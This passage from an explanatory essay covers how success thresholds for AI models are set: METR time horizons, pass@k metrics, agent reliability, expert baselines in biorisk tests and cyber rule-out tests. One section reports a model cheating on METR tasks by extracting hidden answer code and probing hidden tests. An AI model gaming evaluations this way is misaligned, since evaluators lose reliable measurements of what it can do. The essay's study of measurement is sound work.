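When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate declines as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Because an attempt can only succeed or fail, the 50% horizon is a median criterion.

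For Claude Opus 4.6, METR calculated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve, so anyone can calculate the horizon it implies at higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Task length on the curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

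METR does not publish the last three values, and the curve fits very short tasks poorly, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a buyer who needs 95% reliability should expect it only on tasks that take minutes, although the model's headline figure is 12 hours.

### Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview at two success rates

METR's figures also depend on the version of its task suite. METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval using the larger suite of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1. The table uses version 1.1.

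| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | roughly 4 hours |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. METR later corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 42-minute figure comes from an online comment by METR's Thomas Kwa, apparently about Opus 4.5. For Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (May 2026) reports the 50% figure, but METR warns that its suite cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Naam, a critic, read the 80% figure loosely off METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

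Suppose a company wants an agent for jobs that take a person two hours. Opus 4.5 qualifies if the company requires a 50% success rate but not if it requires 80%, while Mythos Preview qualifies at both rates.

The decision rule also matters because the confidence intervals are so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. With a threshold of eight hours, the model would pass under a point-estimate rule but fail under a confidence-bound rule. METR calculates its intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, which accounts for the clustering that makes simpler methods inaccurate. The intervals still leave out errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and METR had measured those times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

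*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much those errors matter. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The measure is therefore much better suited to tracking progress than to deciding whether one model clears a limit set in hours.

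Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore far easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

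METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

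### What a 50% success rate means for a single task

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model always solves the same half of two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each of them. In METR's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

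A model with a 50% success rate could do a good deal of work dependably if users could tell in advance whether their task was one it usually completes or one it usually fails. They can't learn this from the success rate across all the tasks.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR's main reason for not reporting a 99% horizon is a shortage of tasks. It estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite has about 230. That estimate is close to the 299 flawless runs needed to show 99% success with 95% confidence. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

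Broken tasks also make it hard to measure horizons at high success rates. If the scoring rejects correct solutions on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent succeeds only 98% of the time, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same faults would make little difference to the 50% horizon.

METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same of the 99% horizon. That may be enough for a forecast, but a buyer needs to know the level a model has reached today. METR also points out that some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences and mistakes are hard to spot. An agent that processes 1,000 payments a month would get 20 wrong at 98% and 200 wrong at 80%.

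The similar growth rates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR showed this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Under a rule that required a 50% horizon of ten hours, the real model would have passed and an improved version that made no mistakes on easy tasks would have failed.

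Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In METR's comparison, the curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks had the same slope for every model. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two rank models identically and grow at the same rate. The 80% horizon then adds no information about a particular model beyond what its 50% horizon provides.

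### Two meanings of "80% success"

The 80% in an 80% horizon can be a model's success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length or on a task picked at random from all those of that length. For example, if three tasks each take a human an hour, a model might solve the easy one 98% of the time, the middle one 80% and the hard one 20%. Its success rate is then 80% on the typical task but only 66% on a random one, because the hard task lowers the average far more than the easy one raises it. At the 50% level, the two effects cancel. If the model solved the middle task half the time, the same differences in difficulty would give about 94% on the easy task and 6% on the hard one, so the average would also be 50%.

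The online reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* applied this distinction to METR's results. Its statistical model, a type long used to score school examinations, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes on a typical task and 0.8 minutes on a random one. METR had reported about 15 minutes, a figure that the author argued described typical tasks and therefore overstated practical ability about tenfold.

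Kwa replied that METR never calculates a typical difficulty. It fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks and finds the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success. He considered this closer to measuring success on a random task than on a typical one. He also pointed to the most recent model in the reanalysis, apparently Opus 4.5, for which the author's figures were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's 42 minutes.

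Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that success on a random task is the right definition. He had used it in a model of his own, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, while those in the reanalysis were about a tenth of METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose length someone had only estimated. If an estimator puts a ten-hour task at two hours, it looks like an exceptionally hard two-hour task. The reanalysis counts such errors as real variation in difficulty, which shortens the horizon for random tasks. Barry calculated his horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

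The author conceded that it was wrong to say METR's method measures success on a typical task, but did not accept that it measures success on a random one. The author thought it measures a third quantity that matches neither definition, and that 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

Barry's explanation is plausible, since METR found that one in five estimates misses the true length by more than a factor of four. But the size of the gap is still uncertain, because tasks of equal length do differ in difficulty. Most buyers need the figure for random tasks, since they rarely know whether their next job is typical. At the 80% level, nobody has yet established that figure to within a factor of ten.

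### How to score an agent that cheats

The definition of success can change the result even more than the required success rate does. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

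METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. METR considered none of these figures robust.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants working software. But this rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate ability, because it gives a model credit for work it didn't do. METR instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model it was testing was not far beyond its competitors.

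Evaluators who set a pass criterion for agents therefore have to decide in advance what counts as cheating and how to score it. Otherwise they could choose the verdict after seeing the results, for example with a limit of 24 hours.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A success rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks unaided. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore a few hours at most, while Mythos Preview's had already been estimated at 16 hours or more on METR's tasks.

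At 80% success the difference looks larger. Naam estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that benchmark projections are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap, and possibly much of it, comes from how each side measures task length. METR's human testers lack background knowledge of the task, much like new employees, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR lists as ten hours might then count as one hour inside a company.

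Success rates also vary widely by type of task within OpenAI's averages. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. An agent used only to monitor training runs could therefore come close to meeting an 80% requirement, but it would fall far short on the other two kinds of task.

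### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks that repeat each task can also report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts at the same task, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. The table shows three agents that all have an average success rate of 90%.

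| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the others | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the others | 90% | 90% |

The third agent is the best by pass^8 and the worst by pass@8. A company that needs a weekly report written without supervision should therefore choose the third agent, while a programmer who can automatically test eight attempts and keep one that works should choose either of the others.

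Raising k, the number of attempts per task, makes a given threshold harder to reach for pass^k and easier for pass@k. An agent that is equally good at every task needs a success rate of 98.7% per attempt to achieve a pass^8 of 90%. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent always solves, and pass@k approaches the share that it can solve at all. For GPT-5, those shares would be about one third and two thirds. If it succeeded in half its attempts at the tasks it solves inconsistently, its pass^5 would already be 34% and its pass@5 66%.

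Raising an agent's measured success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, this method gives a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%. Evaluators usually avoid the bias by calculating the share of all possible groups of five attempts that contain only successes. Here, that is 56 of 252 groups, or 22%.

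### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents have become more dependable as their average success rates have risen. The Princeton University researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

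Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness compares success under the altered conditions with success under normal ones.
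- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence in its answer with the actual result.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

The metric for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The value for a single task is 1 if the agent always or never solves it and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. An agent that fails every attempt therefore scores 1, so a criterion based on this metric also needs a minimum success rate.

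Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in other runs, so pass@k was clearly higher than pass^k. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

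Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. Newer models gave more realistic confidence ratings overall, but on GAIA their ratings were not much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and some of the latest models' ratings were worse. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

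The metrics that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of accuracy can't be independent of it when accuracy is close to 100%. An agent that succeeds in 99% of attempts must score at least 0.96 for consistent outcomes, however its failures are distributed. The metric also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few attempts. With five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

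The small number of tasks limits the τ-bench findings in particular. Even if an agent solved all 26 tasks every time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it can solve at least 89% of such tasks. The researchers caution that the two benchmarks cover few of the jobs agents do, that they tried only one set of agent software on each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. They also set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where possible, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

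The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, so an agent can make up for erratic results with good confidence ratings. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint because including it in the average would hide rare but severe failures. They suggest that organizations could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to regular use.

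The success rate an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can help a programmer who reviews every change, but may be unacceptable for issuing refunds without supervision.

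## Limits taken from human performance, from the median expert to the best

A company that wants an agent to issue refunds unsupervised could require it to do the job as well as the staff who do it now. Human performance is a convenient limit when nobody knows what score a task needs. AI developers also use it to judge whether a model knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. But experts' scores vary widely, so an evaluator has to decide which experts to test, under what conditions, and which point in their range of scores to use as the limit.

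Suppose experts' scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The median expert scores 30%, and an expert at the 80th percentile scores 38.4%. A model that scores 35% beats the median expert but not the one at the 80th percentile. The 80th percentile is the stricter limit if the test measures a useful skill, but the more lenient one if it measures a dangerous skill, because the model can score up to 38% before anyone treats it as dangerous.

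In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, compared several AI models with virologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and outperformed 75% of the virologists, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outperformed 81%. Both exceeded the median expert, but only Gemini exceeded the 80th percentile.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, and 221 of them include an image. The questions came from 68 virologists, who needed at least a year of graduate research and averaged almost six. Other experts reviewed each question, and SecureBio removed any questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

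To obtain a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions from the areas in which they considered themselves expert. Even with internet access, they answered only 22.1% correctly on average. The question format partly explains the low score. Respondents had to select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect one, as Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

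Matching questions to experts raises the human scores, and therefore the limit, above what virologists would achieve on randomly chosen questions. It also means that humans and models answer different sets of questions, so a model's score on the whole test is not directly comparable with the virologists' 22.1%. SecureBio's percentiles avoid this problem by comparing a model with each virologist on that virologist's own questions.

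SecureBio and Anthropic call the 22.1% an average, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls it the median. An average and a median can be far apart if a few experts score much higher than the rest.

The choice of human percentile no longer affects the verdict on leading models, because they outperform even the best virologist tested. Google released the first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before.

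The virologists' low scores also need careful interpretation because the test partly measures how often an individual agrees with the few experts who settled on the correct answers. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contain so much of the field's shared opinion. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the official answers, and SecureBio now wonders how to measure progress when experts are no longer a reliable standard.

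### OpenAI's median, consensus and percentile baselines

OpenAI uses four biology tests, with three kinds of human baseline. The table shows how GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, compared with each.

| Test | Human baseline | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions from SecureBio | 22.1%, described as the median expert | Above |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 54%, expert consensus | Below |
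| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80%, expert consensus | Just above if refusals count as correct, otherwise below |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 36.4%, 80th percentile of experts | Below |

In ProtocolQA, test-takers see a published laboratory protocol with serious errors added and a description of the failed result, and must say how to fix the procedure. Its baseline comes from 19 scientists with PhDs. TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in unpublished protocols that scientists have followed in their own laboratories, and its baseline comes from 12 experts with PhDs. OpenAI calls the 80th percentile an "indicative threshold". An earlier model had the same results on the first three tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

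A consensus baseline can be much higher or lower than a typical expert's score. Suppose 19 experts answer yes-or-no questions independently, and the majority answer counts as the consensus. The majority is right 81% of the time if each expert is right 60% of the time, but only 19% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A model that misses a consensus baseline may therefore still be better than most of the experts. A typical attacker is more likely to have access to one expert than to 19.

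Refusals complicate the comparison too. A model that declines to answer may know the answer, and someone who bypasses its safeguards could obtain it. OpenAI therefore calculates the tacit knowledge score in two ways, and the verdict depends on which score it uses.

Although GPT-5.5 Instant fell short of two of the four baselines, OpenAI treats it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a classification that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI regards its evaluation results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more.

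### What a dozen experts can establish

A percentile estimated from 12 people is very imprecise. In the bell-curve example, the true 80th percentile is 38.4%. If an evaluator draws 12 experts at random and uses the third-best score as the 80th percentile, the estimate will fall between 30% and 46% in 95% of draws. With 20 experts, the range is still about 32% to 45%. The median is only slightly more precise, with a range of roughly 23% to 37% for 12 experts.

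These errors can change whether a model passes even if its own score is exact. A model that scores 35% is above the true median and below the true 80th percentile, but it would score below the median of 12 experts in about 7% of draws and beat the third-best of them in 23%. There is also a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 experts are below the true 80th percentile.

An evaluator who wants to avoid overlooking a dangerous model can set the limit at a lower confidence bound for the 80th percentile of expert scores. With 12 experts and at least 95% confidence, that bound is the sixth-best expert's score, which is close to the group's median. So a cautious evaluator with this few experts gains almost nothing by choosing the 80th percentile over the median.

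Short tests also inflate high percentiles. If each expert answers only 30 questions, luck adds about 8 points of scatter to their scores. The median stays near 30%, but the measured 80th percentile rises from 38% to about 41% because some of the top scorers were lucky. Luck inflates the best score even more. On World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, the pre-release GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

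### Anthropic's comparison with the best people

The right comparison group depends on the threat. Anthropic's CB-1 category covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace world-leading specialists in developing new ones. One of Anthropic's limits for CB-1 is the average expert score of 22.1% on the virology test. A model that only matched the average expert would not meet the definition of CB-2, so CB-2 needs a higher limit.

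In one test for CB-2, participants receive a small set of measurements showing how well certain RNA sequences perform an unnamed function. They must predict the results for other sequences and design new ones that perform as well as possible. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

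Anthropic sets two limits, the 75th percentile of these people and the best individual score, and compares a model's average over eight attempts with each. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card reports that the model fell short of the 75th percentile for design but exceeded the 90th for prediction. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 does not match top professionals at designing sequences but may match them at predicting their function. It considers the test an early indicator, with passing necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous capability. Sequence design matters because many routes to a weapon, from enhancing a pathogen to designing a toxin, begin with it.

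The best human score is a less stable limit than a percentile because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. On the bell curve with a mean of 30%, the best of 12 people would score 46% on average, the best of 57 would score 53% and the best of 500 would score 60%. A model could drop below the limit simply because Dyno had tested more applicants.

People and models worked under similar but not identical conditions. Dyno told participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Models had two hours of computing with their tools and could process a million tokens (pieces of text). These allowances are hard to compare. When Anthropic gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview both improved. Anthropic does not compare these results with the human ones because the participants had no such reports.

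An evaluator may also keep using an outdated statistic because it has a human baseline. Anthropic found that the median quality of a model's designs distinguished recent models better than the quality of the best design. Opus 4.8 had a median score of 6.84 and Mythos Preview 8.98, while their best designs scored 10.06 and 11.22. But Anthropic sets no limit for the median because it has no human results for it.

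For two long virology tasks, Anthropic uses a fixed limit of 0.80 instead of a human percentile. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 on these tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 0.81 and 0.87. It exceeded the limit on both tasks, although its average was only 0.01 higher than that of Opus 4.8. The difference had little practical effect because Anthropic already applied its CB-1 safeguards to both models.

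The verdict on CB-2 depends mainly on expert judgement. Specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave the model 3 and a third gave it 0, so the chemists' median was 3 but their mean was 2. No expert has given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would notice.

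Some tests have limits that are not based on human performance. In one, a model must pick which of five similar protein designs binds to its target. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) proposes 50% correct answers as the level of concern, compared with 20% for guessing. OpenAI reasons that errors compound over the steps of a biological project, so a model becomes much more useful only when each step succeeds fairly often. This ties the limit to the harm, which a human percentile does not do. But a project with five steps would succeed only 3% of the time at 50% per step, compared with 33% at 80%, so the same argument could support a higher limit. If a team can repeat failed steps, it would need a lower success rate per step, which supports a lower limit.

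### What passing or failing an expert baseline shows

Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, examined how eight AI companies test for biological risks. They consider a low score on such tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score "highly ambiguous". Answering questions about laboratory work does not demonstrate the hands-on skill to do it, and the tests provide little evidence about whether an attacker could get access to a suitable laboratory.

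Ho and Berg's criticism applies more to ProtocolQA than to the Virology Capabilities Test. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and an attacker could look up the correct published protocol. The virology test covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, so they consider it substantially more informative.

SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a novice would not know enough to ask the detailed questions in the virology test. But it replies that manuals and the models themselves can guide a novice to the point where expert advice becomes necessary. This is plausible, but only experiments with novices in real laboratories could confirm it.

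In an Anthropic exercise that was closer to real work, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team used the model, so the exercise could not show how well they would have done without it.

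Failing a baseline is reassuring only if the test is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. OpenAI's tests of its o1-preview model in 2024 did not clearly meet both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help novices because they would lack hands-on laboratory skills, and cited three multiple-choice tests:

- On ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81%, while human experts with internet access had scored about 79%. The test was fairly easy, but the model did not fail it.
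- On tacit knowledge, a nearly finished version scored 69%. OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison, so nobody could tell whether this was a failure.
- On planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA, the model scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%. But these problems may be harder than some of the steps needed to make a weapon, so failing them proves little.

OpenAI has since added expert baselines and made ProtocolQA open-ended. The new format is more realistic, because laboratory workers don't choose from a list of answers. It is also harder, so a score below the baseline is less reassuring than it would be on the multiple-choice version.

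The developers reply that they do not treat a high score as proof of danger. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. OpenAI gives a similar reason for classifying GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity, although it is not certain the model has the capability. Ho and Berg considered Anthropic's decision largely justified despite their doubts about the tests.

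This reply is convincing for models that exceed a baseline, but it doesn't help with models that fall below it. A developer who relaxes safeguards after a low score still needs to show that the test was easier than the real task.

### Average drivers and careful ones

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The Act defines this comparison group by how people drive and doesn't name a percentile. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the principles in June 2025.

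Careful and competent drivers are safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose nine in ten drivers cause one crash per million miles and the tenth causes 11. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two crashes per million miles, although the median driver causes only one. A self-driving car that causes 1.5 is better than the average but worse than nine drivers in ten.

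The case for using the average is that such a car would still save lives. If it replaced a representative group of drivers, it would prevent a quarter of their crashes, and waiting for a better car would forgo that benefit. But if mainly careful drivers bought the car, their crashes would rise by half. Driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver is also an offence in Britain, so it would be odd to approve a machine that regularly drove that way.

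The stricter standard is harder to measure because a driver's crash record doesn't show how carefully that person usually drives. A regulator could leave out crashes that involved alcohol, phones or speeding, but would also have to estimate how many miles people drove in those conditions. The limit depends heavily on what is excluded. In the example, leaving out the riskiest tenth of drivers lowers it from two crashes per million miles to one.

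## Showing that a dangerous capability or a rare failure is absent

Crashes happen often enough for a regulator to count them. Evaluators of AI models often have the harder task of showing that a model cannot do something dangerous, or that it causes a particular harm less often than some very low rate. In these cases, a compliant model is one that lacks the capability or stays below the rate.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview attempt "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

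Mythos Preview can carry out this attack, but a median criterion would classify it as unable to because most of its attempts failed. At a success rate of 30% per attempt, an attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. That range would be far too wide for a company that needs a dependable agent, but it hardly matters here, because even at a 7% success rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

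### When one success is enough

Under an any-success criterion, one genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability. A series of failures does not prove that the capability is absent, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail ten attempts in a row 60% of the time. A model that should lack the capability passes only if every attempt fails. Each extra attempt makes passing harder, so evaluators need to fix the number of attempts beforehand.

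Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, writes in *When Success Rates Mislead* that retries matter most for attackers who can attack many targets, try again after a failure and expect few consequences if someone notices. An intelligence agency that wants to enter one particular system instead needs a high success rate within very few attempts, because its first failure may alert the defenders, who can then close the route.

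AISI's simulation resembles the first situation. AISI describes the networks as small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that actions that would set off alarms in a real network had no consequences. Three successes in ten therefore show that the model can succeed against poorly protected networks, but not how it would do against a guarded one.

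Retries also help only if the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has given them control of a network, but someone with ten protocols for growing a virus does not know which is right and would need laboratory time and materials to try each one. In biology, the typical quality of a model's answers can therefore matter more than the quality of its best answer.

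### What a success costs

Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who pays $1 per attempt will spend only about $100 for each success. Irregular therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In one of its tests, a model had to exploit a badly used encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so each success cost $224. In another test, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at about $40 per run, so each success cost $965.

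The more successful attack was thus over four times as expensive. Irregular considers both challenges practically solved, because many criminals could afford either sum.

The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker would pay more. For the encryption challenge, half of attackers would succeed within 41 runs, which cost about $160. To be 95% sure of success, an attacker would need to budget for 175 runs, or about $670.

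With cost per success, evaluators can stop testing once they have spent as much as a realistic attacker could. The any-success criterion has no such stopping point. But cost results go out of date quickly. A task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests repeating the tests or also reporting the number of tokens. It also recommends adding a buffer, since attackers may have better tools than the evaluators. If a failed attempt would end the attack, the success rate is still the better measure.

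### Which run counts in Anthropic's rule-out tests

AI developers often set a rule-out threshold, a score below which they conclude that a dangerous capability is absent. If a model scores above it, the developer can no longer rule out the capability with that test, though the model may still lack it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 uses such thresholds to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The statistic compared with the threshold varies from test to test.

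| Test | Limit | Statistic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | over 50% solved | mean of ten trials | 21 of 45 (below) |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | best run | 252 times (above) |
| Improving a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | best run | 0.975 (above) |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4 times faster | mean | 16.5 times (above) |
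| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 | best run | 19.5 (above) |
| A set of small research projects | 0.6 | weighted mean over projects | 0.604 (above) |
| Survey of 18 staff members | 3 times their normal productivity | median | 2 times (below) |

The software problems belong to a lower threshold, for tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours.

For the low-level code and the robot, the choice of statistic made no difference, because the model's mean or median also exceeded the limit. For the text-based task, however, the best run scored 0.975 but the mean was below 0.9, so a criterion based on the mean would have ruled the capability out.

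The best run is the right statistic if someone can score many attempts and keep the best, as a researcher who wants faster code usually can. Fully automating a researcher's job also requires dependable work, which the mean describes better. The best run is the more cautious choice for an early warning, but its score tends to rise with the number of runs. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A single run exceeds 0.9 11% of the time, the best of ten runs 67% of the time, and the best of thirty 96% of the time.

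On the software problems, scoring by the mean made it easier for the model to stay under the limit. The model solved 21 of 45, and 23 would have exceeded the limit. If Anthropic had instead counted every problem that the model solved at least once in ten trials, two more problems would have put it over.

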